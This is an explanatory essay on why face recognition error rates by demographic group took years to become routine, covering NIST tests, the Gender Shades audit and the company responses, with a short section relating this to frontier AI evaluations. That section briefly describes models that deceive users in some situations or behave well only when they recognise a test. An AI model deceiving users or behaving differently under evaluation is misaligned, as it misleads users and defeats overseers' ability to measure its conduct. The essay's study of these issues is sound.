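# Why error rates by demographic group took years to become standard in AI testing, and what this implies for frontier AI evaluations

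## What disaggregated error evaluation is and how it spread

In a disaggregated evaluation, testers report an AI system's results separately for each group of people or each condition, not only as an average. The groups are usually defined by sex, age, race or country of birth. A group that combines two or more attributes, such as darker-skinned women, is called an intersectional subgroup. Much of the method's history is in face recognition. Researchers in that field have measured differences in error between groups since the early 2000s, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main test of commercial face recognition algorithms, did not publish its first full report on those differences until December 2019.

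*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) explains the need for the method with a small example. A test set holds 90 people from group A and 10 from group B, and the system classifies everyone in A correctly and everyone in B incorrectly. Overall accuracy is each group's accuracy weighted by its share of the test set, so it is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 0%, or 90%. That figure does not reveal that the system fails for everyone in B. It also depends on the mix of groups in the test set. The same system would score 99% with 99 people from A and one from B, and 50% with 50 people from each.

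Error rates also differ by group in systems that don't analyze faces. Barocas and colleagues cite a study in which five commercial speech recognition systems all got far more words wrong for Black speakers than for white speakers, and another in which six object classifiers did worse on photographs of household goods from poorer countries. Medicine has a comparable practice of reporting results by group. The US Food and Drug Administration requires drug developers to break down clinical trial results by race, gender and age.

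### How a face recognition system makes errors

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, NIST, December 2019) describes how face recognition systems work. A detector finds the face in a photograph. An extractor, typically a neural network, turns the face into a template, which is a list of numbers that carries information about identity. A comparator computes a similarity score from two templates, on a scale that each vendor defines. The operator picks a threshold, and the system declares a match whenever the score reaches it.

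In one-to-one use, or verification, the system compares a new photograph with a single stored one, as when someone unlocks a phone or passes through a border gate. It can go wrong in two ways. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between two different people that the system wrongly declares a match. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two photos of one person that it wrongly rejects. Given M scores from pairs of different people and N scores from pairs of the same person, a tester computes the two rates at threshold T as follows:

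FMR(T) = (different-person scores at or above T) / M

FNMR(T) = (same-person scores below T) / N

Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate, so every setting is a compromise between them.

One-to-many use, or identification, means searching a whole database for a face. The usual measure of false alarms is the false positive identification rate, the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a match. A difference between groups that looks negligible in a single comparison can become large in a search. If a search consists of N independent comparisons, each with false match rate f, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − f)^N. With f at 1 in 100,000 and 10,000 people in the database, the chance is about 10%. For a group whose f is ten times higher, searched against a database of people from the same group, it is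 about 63%. Some search algorithms do not work by separate comparisons. For those, NIST advises in *FRTE Demographics*, its summary page on the subject, that testers have to measure search errors directly.

In police investigations, an operator may set the threshold to zero, so that every search returns, say, the 50 closest faces for a person to review. The false positive identification rate is then 100% for every group, so it no longer differs between them. The reviewer's accuracy is what matters at that point, and a test of the algorithm cannot measure it.

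The harm an error does also depends on how the system is used. After a false non-match on a phone, the owner has to try again, but a false positive in a search for a suspect can lead to a false accusation or detention.

### Why both rates have to come from one threshold

A demographic differential is a difference in an error rate between demographic groups at the same threshold. The shared threshold matters because the vast majority of deployed systems apply one fixed threshold to everyone in front of the camera.

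In a hypothetical system, group A has a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 and a false non-match rate of 2% at the operating threshold, while group B has a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 and a false non-match rate of 1%. A tester who publishes only false non-match rates will conclude that the system serves B better. Another tester might raise the threshold for B until its false match rate also falls to 1 in 100,000, which raises B's false non-match rate to 4%. This tester will report that the system rejects B twice as often as A and that the two groups have equal false match rates. Both reports miss that the system, as used, mistakes two different people from group B for the same person a hundred times as often as it does two people from group A.

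The second mistake is common in the literature. Grother and colleagues observe that most academic studies report false non-match rates at a fixed false match rate, which hides the differences that a single threshold would expose. They advise readers to discount one paper partly for this reason. The pattern in the invented case has also been found in real data. Researchers at the Florida Institute of Technology, whose work Grother and colleagues summarise, tested four algorithms on American mugshots and found more false matches and fewer false non-matches for African Americans than for Caucasians.

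NIST's own table of one-to-one algorithms follows the fixed-threshold rule. For false matches, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall rate of 0.00003, then computes the rate for every combination of five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. Each comparison pairs two people of the same sex, age band and region. In a US Department of Homeland Security study, pairing strangers by age, sex and race produced false match rates about 100 times as high as pairing them at random. An impostor at a border gate would presumably pick the passport of someone who looks similar, so random pairing understates the risk of a false match.

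Even a correctly measured difference in error rates between demographic groups may not be caused by the demographic trait itself. In the mugshots that NIST used in 2019, Black faces had the lowest false non-match rates, but Grother and colleagues warn that this might reflect the time between photographs, because ageing strongly affects that error. Barocas and colleagues distinguish confirmatory evaluations, which test a stated hypothesis and account for every other factor that could affect performance, from exploratory ones, which search for differences that deserve further study. They regard most of the famous disaggregated evaluations as exploratory.

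### Face recognition is not gender classification

Public debate often confuses gender classification with face recognition. A gender classifier assigns a single photograph to a category that its developers fixed in advance, and its typical error is a wrong label. It does not compare face templates or identify anyone. *Gender Shades*, the 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru that did most to make disaggregated evaluation famous, tested three commercial gender classifiers.

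Grother and colleagues object that people have widely cited that work as evidence against face recognition, which it did not examine. The correction is fair, and it matters for tracing cause and effect, because a company can repair its gender classifier without changing its recognition product. But when they ran the analogous tests on recognition algorithms, they found demographic differences in most of them, chiefly in false matches.

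### A short chronology

Much of the history depends on who ran a test and on what terms. A vendor test is an ongoing test to which companies submit their products. NIST's was called the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) until 2023 and is now called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). Such a test can use a sequestered test set, meaning data that developers never see, so that they cannot tune their products to it. An external audit is a test of a company's product by people outside the company, with or without its consent. Barocas and colleagues avoid the word "audit", which in other industries implies an official examination with agreed responsibilities, but the looser sense is now common in AI.

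- March 2003: Phillips, Grother and colleagues (2003), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002*, reported that commercial systems generally recognised men more easily than women and older people more easily than younger ones.
- January 2011: Phillips, Jiang and colleagues (2011), in *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*, showed that, at the strict settings security uses require, Western algorithms did better on Caucasian faces and East Asian algorithms on East Asian faces.
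- 2012: Klare, Burge and colleagues, in *Face Recognition Performance*, found three commercial systems less accurate on women, Black people and people aged 18 to 30.
- October 2016: Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology published *The Perpetual Line-Up*, an investigation of American police practice, and in its chapter *Racial Bias* the researchers described studies of the problem as "few and far between" and reported that two major companies did not test for it.
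- 2018: Buolamwini and Gebru published *Gender Shades*, with higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for women or for darker-skinned people overall.
- December 2019: NIST published its full report, which covered 189 algorithms and found false positive rates that often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100.
- July 2022: NIST issued draft summary measures, of which the leading candidate, as Biometric Update reported in *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, divides the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean across groups.
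- April 2023: the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police published tests that they had run with Britain's National Physical Laboratory, in order, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), to learn how their algorithm performed in operational conditions.
- December 2025: the British government published the same laboratory's test of the algorithm that searches the Police National Database, which, the official *Summary* (2025) concedes, was likelier in some circumstances to return wrong results for some demographic groups.

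Rounds of testing before the 2002 vendor test had already split their results by lighting, pose and the time between photographs, as Phillips and colleagues recount in the full evaluation report. The 2002 test was the first to split results by characteristics of the people photographed, and it used only sex and age. The images came from an archive of Mexican visa applications.

NIST had been reporting demographic effects in one-to-one algorithms roughly every month since 2017, using smaller sets of photographs, so Barocas and colleagues understate its earlier work when they write that it "finally" conducted its own disaggregated evaluation in 2019. The 2019 report extended the work to four large government collections, with 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, and for the first time to one-to-many search.

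By late 2026, testing by group is well established, but the differences it measures persist. An international standard, ISO/IEC (2024), sets out ways to calculate them, including NIST's ratio of the worst group to the geometric mean. Science & Technology in Policing's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* records the National Physical Laboratory's later test of another vendor's live system. In September, Singal's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) reported that NIST's latest one-to-one results still varied by group. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a second-hand summary of a Guardian story, British police inspectors found in November that the algorithm used on stored images was still more likely to wrongly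 flag people from ethnic minorities.

### What "standard" can mean

How long disaggregated evaluation took to become standard, and whether it has done so yet, depends on what the word means.

"Standard" can mean that testers or companies routinely publish results by group. NIST has done this for one-to-one algorithms in its test since about 2017. It is much less clear that companies do it when they test their own products. Barocas and colleagues know of comparatively few prominent disaggregated evaluations by development teams, and suggest that this may be because companies do not usually disclose them.

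It can also mean that someone independent of the developer produces the results. In the summer of 2002, ten companies took their face recognition systems to a US naval base in Dahlgren, Virginia, and ran them under government supervision on images they had never seen. Face recognition therefore had independent error rates, at least by sex and age, well before reporting them became routine. Outside testers can often see only a product's outputs, though, and may lack the resources for a comprehensive test.

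The most demanding meaning of "standard" is that a bad result changes what companies sell or what customers use. That requires someone to decide how large a difference between groups is too large. In 2019 Grother and colleagues wrote that the tolerable degree of difference "has never been formally specified in any biometric application". A buyer could install an algorithm without breaking any rule, even after learning from NIST's charts that it confused people in some groups a hundred times as often as people in others.

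One of these meanings can apply without the others, and an explanation that works for one may fail for another. For example, a reporting law might make publication routine without changing any purchases, and a scandal might drive a product off the market without leading to regular testing.

### Dangerous-capability and propensity evaluations

Similar questions now arise for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do serious harm, such as helping someone carry out a biological or cyber attack. Testers try to draw out the model's strongest performance, and a high score is a cause for concern. A propensity evaluation puts a model in many situations and measures how often it behaves badly when it could, for example by deceiving its user. Averages can mislead here too. A model that is honest in 99% of test situations may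 deceive its user every time in one kind of situation, just as the face classifier with 90% accuracy failed everyone in group B. For propensity evaluations, the useful breakdown is usually by condition instead of by group of people. One such condition is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change its behaviour. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, a single average over the whole test will overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use.

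## Why it took so long: labels, incentives and disputed measures

By March 2003 researchers had good evidence that commercial face recognition worked better for some groups than for others, and by 2012 the evidence covered race as well as sex and age. Yet NIST didn't begin to report results by group regularly until about 2017. The delay came partly from technical problems, such as missing labels and small samples, and partly from vendors and their customers, who had little reason to look for differences between groups.

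### What researchers knew by 2012

In the main part of the 2002 vendor test, systems from eight companies had to pick the right person out of a database of 37,437 people. Phillips and colleagues reported that the top systems succeeded 6 to 9 percentage points more often for men than for women. On average, these systems identified 62% of people aged 18 to 22 and 74% of people aged 38 to 42. The summary lists the best system's rates as 78% for men and 79% for women, but the figure for women is probably a misprint. That system identified 73% of people overall, and the database held almost equal numbers of men and women, so 69% would fit.

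To check that the result did not depend on one database, they repeated the comparison on twelve separate databases of 3,000 people each. Every system identified men more often than women in all twelve. False matches were less one-sided, with four of the eight systems wrongly accepting men more often than women.

The charts identified every company by name, and a NIST news release announced the findings on sex and age. Phillips and colleagues also advised buyers to estimate a system's performance for the demographic mix of its expected users before installing it. The test's sponsors included the FBI, the State Department and the Transportation Security Administration, so the advice went to agencies likely to need it.

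The 2002 test revealed little about race, because 98.4% of the images showed people born in Mexico. In February 2004 Patrick Grother of NIST published a supplement to Phillips and colleagues on the next largest group, 639 people from China who had applied for visas in Mexico. At a false match rate of 1%, seven of the eight systems verified them more reliably than the general population. Cognitec's system accepted 93% of genuine Chinese applicants and 90% of applicants in general. In searches of the full database the gap widened to 91% against 73%, which Grother attributed largely to Chinese faces having few lookalikes in a database of mostly Mexican faces. Grother again named the companies, and remarked that nobody had publicly documented the effect of ethnicity "in any systematic and large scale way".

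Phillips and colleagues took up that question in 2011, using thirteen algorithms from NIST's 2006 test. Eight came from France, Germany and the United States, and five from China, Japan and Korea. They put the algorithms' similarity scores on a common scale and summed them within each group to make one "Western" and one "East Asian" algorithm. Each comparison paired a photograph taken under studio lighting with one taken in uncontrolled light, such as in a corridor. At low false match rates, each combined algorithm did better on faces from its own part of the world. Combining the algorithms suited a study of where they came from, but buyers could not learn from the paper how a particular product performed by race.

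The 2012 study by Klare and colleagues came closer to what a buyer would want to know. It used 102,942 mugshots from the sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, with two photographs of each person and up to 8,000 people in each group's test set. Three commercial products, Cognitec's FaceVACS, PittPatt and Neurotechnology's MegaMatcher, did worst on women, Black people and young adults. The methods section lists their names, but they appear in the results only as A, B and C. In conference slides that March, Klare and colleagues had identified the commercial systems only by continent. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence paid for the study, and one of its five authors worked at the FBI. So the government knew that at least three commercial products had this weakness, but a police department reading the paper could not tell how the product it planned to buy had scored.

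### Missing labels

To report error rates by race, testers need to know the race of the people in the photographs, and most collections do not record it. Even in 2019, only one of NIST's four collections, the mugshots, had race labels. For the other three, Grother and colleagues used country of birth as a stand-in for race and limited the analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration. Grother had done much the same with the Chinese visa applicants in 2004, after looking through the photographs to check that birthplace was a reasonable guide to race.

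Public test sets also had few people from some groups. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a well-known government benchmark, and 86.2% of Adience, a set used to test gender classifiers. A system could score well on either while doing badly on darker-skinned faces. The imbalance affected development too. Phillips and colleagues noted in 2011 that every research group in their study had taken part in an earlier government programme whose photographs were 70% Caucasian and 22% East Asian.

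But suitable data did exist for some groups. Pinellas County had taken more than a million digital mugshots since 1994, recording each person's race, sex and age, and Florida's public records laws made them available to researchers. Klare and colleagues found too few Asian people to test and fewer Hispanic people than they wanted, but they had thousands each of Black and white Americans. A vendor could presumably have asked for the same photographs to compare its product's performance on those two groups.

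### Small groups and rare errors

Splitting a test set by group makes each result less precise. If a system's true error rate is p and the tester has n independent images, the measured rate will usually (95% of the time) fall within this margin of the true one:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If the true error rate is 10%, a test on 1,000 images has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, while a test on 50 has a margin of about 8. A tester with 50 images could easily measure about 3% or 17%. Comparing two groups of 50 is harder because both measurements are uncertain. If the true error rates are 10% and 20%, the margin on the difference is about 14 points, so the test will often miss that one group's error rate is double the other's.

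The problem gets worse with intersectional subgroups. NIST's current table for one-to-one algorithms has 50 groups. A thousand images spread evenly over those groups would leave 20 in each, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

Small studies produced conflicting results. *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (Albiero, 2020) describes a study of 159 women and 192 men in which two algorithms did better on men and a third did better on women. Phillips and colleagues mention an earlier study of 130 people that found women easier to recognise. According to Albiero, a 2009 review of twenty-five studies found men slightly easier to recognise but cautioned that other factors were often confounded with sex. Anyone who doubted the 2002 vendor test's finding could cite a study that disagreed with it, although the vendor test included more than a hundred times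 as many people as either small study.

False matches are harder to measure than false non-matches because they are rare at the thresholds that security requires. The 639 Chinese applicants, with one photograph each, make about 204,000 pairs of different people. At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, the expected number of false matches is about two, which is too few for a useful comparison. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of people, so 10,000 people make about 50 million pairs and, at the same rate, about 500 false matches. Each face appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the uncertainty is larger than these counts suggest. A group of 10,000 is still large enough to detect the tenfold and hundredfold differences that NIST reported in 2019.

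More accurate algorithms need larger tests. Phillips and colleagues pointed out in 2003 that a system with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would make about ten errors on 100,000 images, and that a detailed analysis would take a test set several orders of magnitude larger. Jonathan Frankle, a co-author of *The Perpetual Line-Up*, told Undark (2017) that effective tests take "millions of images". Most university researchers could not run tests that large, but government agencies with visa and mugshot archives, and the companies that sold to them, had much less of an excuse.

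### Disagreement about what to measure

Two reasonable testers could reach opposite conclusions about which group a system served better. For example, in the main experiment of the 2011 study, Phillips and colleagues looked only at low false match rates and found that the East Asian algorithm did better on East Asian faces. In a second experiment, with 40 pairs of Caucasian faces and 40 pairs of East Asian faces, they measured accuracy across all possible thresholds. This time both algorithms did better on Caucasian faces, though the Western one had by far the larger gap. The sets of faces also differed, but the researchers thought the focus on low false match rates was the main reason East Asian faces had come out ahead in the first experiment.

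*Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms* (2019) found the same problem in all four algorithms it tested. The size of the racial difference changed with the threshold, and each algorithm needed a higher threshold for East Asian faces than for Caucasian faces to give the same false match rate. The estimates also depended on how the researchers paired images of different people. They recommended measuring racial bias separately for each application.

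A similar problem may explain why two sets of mugshot results seem to conflict. Klare and colleagues found that commercial systems were least accurate on Black faces, whereas NIST's 2019 tests found the fewest false non-matches for Black faces. Klare and colleagues set the false match rate at 0.1% within each group, which in effect gave each group its own threshold. As in the invented case of groups A and B, separate thresholds can turn a group's extra false matches into extra false non-matches. The algorithms could therefore have behaved the same way in both studies, although they were seven years apart and may have differed.

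Researchers also disagreed about causes. Klare and colleagues tested two simple algorithms that learn nothing from training data, and these too did worst on women, Black people and young adults. They concluded that some groups were inherently harder to recognise, and suggested make-up as one reason for women. They ruled out face size because the average distance between the eyes differed by only two pixels between men and women. They also trained their own algorithm on different groups. Training only on Black faces improved recognition of Black faces by nearly 2% over balanced training, which still gave worse results for Black faces than for white ones. Training only on women did not improve recognition of women. A vendor could take these results as evidence that the faces or photographs were the problem, not its product.

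These problems made each difference easy to contest and a single standard report hard to design, but they gave little reason to doubt that differences existed.

### Privacy, time and support inside companies

Collecting the missing labels raises legal and ethical problems. Under European Union data protection law, companies may not process data about racial or ethnic origin unless a specific exception applies. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 38 people who worked on or close to algorithmic fairness. Some had no access to any personal data, while others had a legal duty to collect demographic data and test for discrimination. Many faced hard questions about consent, which categories to use, and whether a private company should guess someone's race.

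Development teams lacked more than labels. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed another 267. Many teams learned of unfair behaviour from customer complaints or press coverage and had no regular process for finding it first. For *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2022), Madaio, Egede and colleagues worked with 33 practitioners on ten teams at three technology companies while the teams planned disaggregated evaluations. The teams had trouble choosing measures, deciding which groups mattered and finding data, and business priorities led them to favour the groups that mattered most to customers.

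These studies are weak evidence about what face recognition companies did in 2005 or 2012, because they cover AI products in general and their participants spoke after *Gender Shades* had made the subject famous. But it seems unlikely that teams had more time or support for such work before anyone outside was asking about it.

### What buyers asked for

By 2016, police face recognition networks in the United States covered about 117 million adults, according to the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law. Police departments buying on that scale could have demanded error rates by race. The center found that San Francisco's police department, which bought its system in 2010, could search at least half a million mugshots with it. The department was a careful buyer by the standards of the time. Undark, drawing on the Georgetown study, reported that it required vendors to demonstrate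 a target level of accuracy, hand over the results of all applicable accuracy tests and submit to further tests. It did not ask them to test for differences in error rates by race, although NIST had advised buyers seven years before the purchase to check performance for their own population.

Some police agencies thought there were no demographic differences to check for. The Perpetual Line-Up quotes a police department in Washington State which said that face recognition "does not see race". It also cites a 2009 newspaper interview in which a systems analyst for the Pinellas County sheriff described the county's software as oblivious to gender, race and age. In 2012, Klare and colleagues used mugshots from the same county to show how much all three affected the accuracy of commercial systems.

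Vendors made a similar assumption. In March 2016 the Georgetown researchers interviewed one engineer from each of two leading companies that sold face recognition to police. Neither engineer could point to a test that explicitly checked for racial bias. They said they trained their algorithms on diverse photographs and assumed the results would be unbiased. That assumption was already doubtful, because balanced training had not removed the gap for Black faces in the 2012 experiments.

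Two anonymous interviews and one contract described in detail are thin evidence for the whole market, but they fit with how seldom anyone else tested. The Georgetown researchers counted only one time since the mid-1990s that NIST had examined racial bias in its vendor tests. Their count omits Grother's 2004 supplement and a 2010 evaluation that, according to Klare and colleagues, also measured accuracy by race, but even three exercises in about twenty years is not regular testing. NIST itself seems to have lost track of some of the early work. When it announced its 2019 report, it said that no previous study had explored demographic effects in one-to-many matching, although its own 2002 test had broken down search results by sex and age.

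### Was it too hard, or was nobody paid to look?

Technical limits best explain the delay in the early years. In 2002 the government's largest test set contained almost nobody from outside Mexico, and an academic with a few hundred photographs could not measure false matches at realistic thresholds. These limits explain the delay less well after 2012. By then Klare and colleagues had published a method and a source of labelled photographs, and the differences in false matches that NIST later found were large enough for a fairly crude test to detect. Two leading vendors apparently had not run even a crude test four years later. A lack of incentive better explains why. Customers did not ask for such tests, no rule required them, and a company that ran one might have found a problem it would then have had to fix or disclose.

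The two explanations lead to different predictions about what happens after outsiders expose a company's failures. If the work is technically hard, repair should be slow, because the company has to collect labelled photographs of the people its system fails, retrain the system and test it on large enough samples. Unexposed competitors should improve at about the same pace, since they need the same data and methods. If the company had no reason to look, it should fix the problem within a release or two. The fixes should also concentrate on the product, groups and type of error that drew attention, while the company's other products and its unexposed competitors lag behind.

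Barocas and colleagues note that the three companies named in *Gender Shades* reduced the differences in error rates between groups in their gender classifiers, and all three released new versions within seven months. This fast repair does not fully show that weak incentives caused the earlier delay. A public audit embarrasses a company, but it also shows the company exactly where its system fails and often supplies a labelled test set. The problem may have been hard to find but easy to fix, so even a well-motivated company could have missed it for years. A better test would compare the named companies with similar ones that the audit did not name but that could read it and use the same test set.

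## The case that public naming changed the companies

The main evidence that public naming changed the companies is Raji and Buolamwini's *Actionable Auditing* (2019). In August 2018 they retested the three companies named in *Gender Shades* and tested two that the first audit had left out. The named companies had sharply reduced their errors on darker-skinned women, while the other two misclassified 22.5% and 31.4% of them. Supporters of this explanation can also point to June 2020, when IBM, Microsoft and Amazon halted sales of face recognition to police after two years of public tests and campaigns.

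### What the first audit measured

For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) needed photographs of people with a wide range of skin tones, with enough women at each tone. They built a new test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, which they chose partly because many of the members were women. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new set, compared with 4.4% of the US government's IJB-A benchmark.

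Buolamwini and Gebru had no race labels, so they labelled skin type instead. Racial categories also differ between countries, and people in one category can have very different skin tones. A dermatologist assigned each face a type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers then grouped types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, because a label taken from a photograph could easily be one step off.

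In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii. They chose Microsoft and IBM for their market share, and Face++ to check whether a system from China would show a different pattern, as Phillips and colleagues had found for face recognition. None of the three companies gave results on existing gender classification benchmarks in its documentation.

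Overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%, which might have looked good enough to sell. But Microsoft's classifier misclassified 20.8% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. For IBM's, the figures were 34.7% and 0.3%. Face++ misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and 0.7% of darker-skinned men, the group it did best on. The test set had about 270 darker-skinned women, so the margin of error on IBM's figure for them is about 6 percentage points, far too small to explain the gap.

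The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so picture quality might have caused some of the difference. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and included both lighter and darker faces. Microsoft's classifier made no mistakes on three of the four groups but misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women. Picture quality was therefore not the main cause, although the researchers acknowledged that facial shape or styles of dress and hair, rather than skin tone itself, might have caused the errors.

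### Private notice, then publicity

The auditors borrowed their disclosure method from software security. A researcher who finds a security flaw usually tells the manufacturer privately, gives it time to respond and then publishes. Raji and Buolamwini call their version coordinated bias disclosure. On 19 December 2017 the auditors sent Microsoft, IBM and Megvii the paper with the company names removed. The full paper, with names, came out on 9 February 2018, at the same time as a *New York Times* story headlined "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy". Buolamwini presented the paper at a conference on 24 February, along with IBM's updated results.

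Raji and Buolamwini argue that three features of this process made companies act. The audit covered several rivals at once, so if one fixed its product, the others would look worse. The companies also had time to prepare a fix before the findings became public, so they could announce improvements instead of denying the problem. The press coverage reached customers and politicians who would never have read a conference paper. They argue that an audit puts no particular company under pressure if it hides the vendors' names, and creates no competition if it covers only one company.

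Earlier face recognition tests partly support this account. In 2012, Klare and colleagues did not disclose which vendor had which result, and vendors showed little sign of reacting. But the 2002 vendor test had named every company, and no comparable rush to fix the products followed, so naming several rivals is evidently not enough by itself. In 2018 the gaps were much larger, the companies were household names, and a national newspaper could explain the result in a headline.

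The dates also suggest that not every company waited for the publicity to start work. IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190. These counts probably start from the December notice, which would put IBM's release two weeks after the *Times* story. Retraining and testing a commercial product in two weeks would be quick, so IBM had probably begun during the private notice period. But IBM knew by then that publication was coming, so its speed is not evidence that a private warning alone would have worked.

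### The results in August 2018

On 21 August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through the three companies' current products. They also tested products from Kairos, a small company whose chief executive had responded publicly to *Gender Shades*, and Amazon, which was promoting its face recognition service, Rekognition, to police. The table gives each product's error rate on darker-skinned women and, in brackets, the gap in percentage points between the groups with its highest and lowest error rates.

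| Company | Named in the first audit? | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% (20.8) | 1.5% (1.5) |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% (33.7) | 4.1% (3.6) |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% (34.4) | 17.0% (16.7) |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% (22.5) |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% (31.4) |

All three named companies improved most on the group the audit had shown they served worst, without having to accept worse results for another group. Their errors on lighter-skinned men barely changed because there were few to begin with, and their overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points.

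Kairos knew about the audit and took it seriously, yet its classifier still had a large gap six months later. This suggests that companies do less to fix their own products after reading about a rival's failure than after being named themselves. But Kairos was much smaller than Microsoft or IBM and may have had fewer people to work on the problem, an explanation that doesn't apply to Amazon.

Beyond changing their classifiers, Microsoft set up a committee on AI ethics in March 2018, and IBM published principles on trust and transparency in May. Neither step shows that the companies began to test every product by demographic group or to publish the results, but both gave later critics commitments to cite against the companies.

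### What the comparison leaves open

To estimate the effect of naming, one would compare the improvement at the named companies with the improvement at the others over the same period:

effect = (named companies' error before − after) − (other companies' error before − after)

Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in May 2017, so how much they had improved by 2018 is unknown. If Amazon's error rate on darker-skinned women had been 31.4% all along, it made no progress while its named rivals cut theirs by 18 to 30 points. If the rate had been 50%, no better than guessing, Amazon improved by about 19 points without being named, roughly as much as Microsoft and more than IBM. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they can't conclude anything about how fast the unnamed companies improved. They note that Amazon's and Kairos's 2018 results looked more like the named companies' results from 2017, which is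 consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it. General progress in accuracy may also explain part of the change.

*Saving Face* (2020), a later audit by Raji, Gebru and colleagues, provides some support. In October 2019 it tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company that no earlier audit had covered, on photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four groups. The gap between the best and worst groups in gender classification was 0.25 points for Microsoft, 0.50 for Amazon and 19.10 for Clarifai. More than a year and a half after the *Times* story, Clarifai had still not fixed the same well-known problem. However, Clarifai also lacks an earlier measurement, and 20 people per group is a small sample even with many photographs of each.

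Amazon's improvement is harder to credit to the gender classification audits. *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, the reply to the follow-up audit from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, dates a "significant set of improvements" to November 2018, before Raji and Buolamwini published the audit in January 2019. Unless Amazon had seen their results earlier, something else prompted that release. One possibility is the American Civil Liberties Union's (ACLU) widely reported test of Rekognition in July 2018, although it tested face recognition, not gender classification.

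#### Did the companies fit the benchmark?

A company could have tuned its classifier to the portraits without improving it on other faces. Raji and Buolamwini say that nobody had given the benchmark to any company before the retest. But the portraits were on parliamentary websites, the paper explained how to rebuild the set, and IBM built its own version. Microsoft's good result on celebrity photographs in 2019 is evidence against narrow tuning for Microsoft. That check is imperfect because celebrity photographs are widely available online and may well have been in the training data. Megvii and IBM were not part of that test, so the evidence for their improvements comes only from the original portraits.

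#### Why IBM's figure was so much lower

IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women using its copy of the benchmark, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. They traced the difference to IBM's decision to count only answers that its classifier gave a confidence score above 99%. Raji and Buolamwini counted the label with the highest score, even when that score was low.

For example, suppose a classifier labels 1,000 darker-skinned women and gets 170 wrong, an error rate of 17%. If 600 of the labels pass the 99% cut-off and 21 of those are wrong, the company can report an error rate of 3.5%. That rate excludes the other 400 women, and the classifier mislabeled 149 of them, or 37%.

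Such a cut-off can also hide differences between groups. In 2017 Buolamwini and Gebru found that IBM's confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. A 99% cut-off on that version would have removed many more darker-skinned women than lighter-skinned men. IBM's method would be reasonable for a customer who discards every low-confidence answer, but a fair report would have to include the share of each group that gets no answer. The auditors' method has a smaller version of this problem, because they left out faces that a product failed to detect.

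#### A repair to one product

Amazon replied to the follow-up audit that the auditors had not examined face recognition, an objection that Grother and colleagues later made too. The named companies' achievement was limited for the same reason. Microsoft, IBM and Megvii had repaired the feature that the auditors tested, but in 2019 NIST still found large demographic differentials in most face recognition algorithms.

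Raji and colleagues found a similar limit within the same family of products. They tested how well Microsoft's and Amazon's services estimated people's ages, counting an answer as correct if it was within eight years. The gaps in accuracy between the best and worst groups were about 29 percentage points, although both companies had nearly closed their gaps in gender classification by then. There were no earlier results for age, so nobody can tell whether those gaps had shrunk, but the contrast fits the prediction that companies fix only what outsiders publicise.

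Some fixes also caused new problems. To get more diverse data after *Gender Shades*, IBM built a dataset called Diversity in Faces from Flickr photographs whose licences allowed reuse, but the people pictured had not agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset. Raji and colleagues question whether a better gender classifier is worth having, since even an accurate one excludes non-binary people and can reinforce stereotypes.

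### The ACLU's test of face recognition

The ACLU avoided the objection about gender classification by testing face recognition itself. *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes how the group loaded 25,000 public arrest photographs into Rekognition and searched them for every member of the House and Senate, using Amazon's default settings. The test cost $12.33. The system wrongly matched 28 members to photographs of people who had been arrested.

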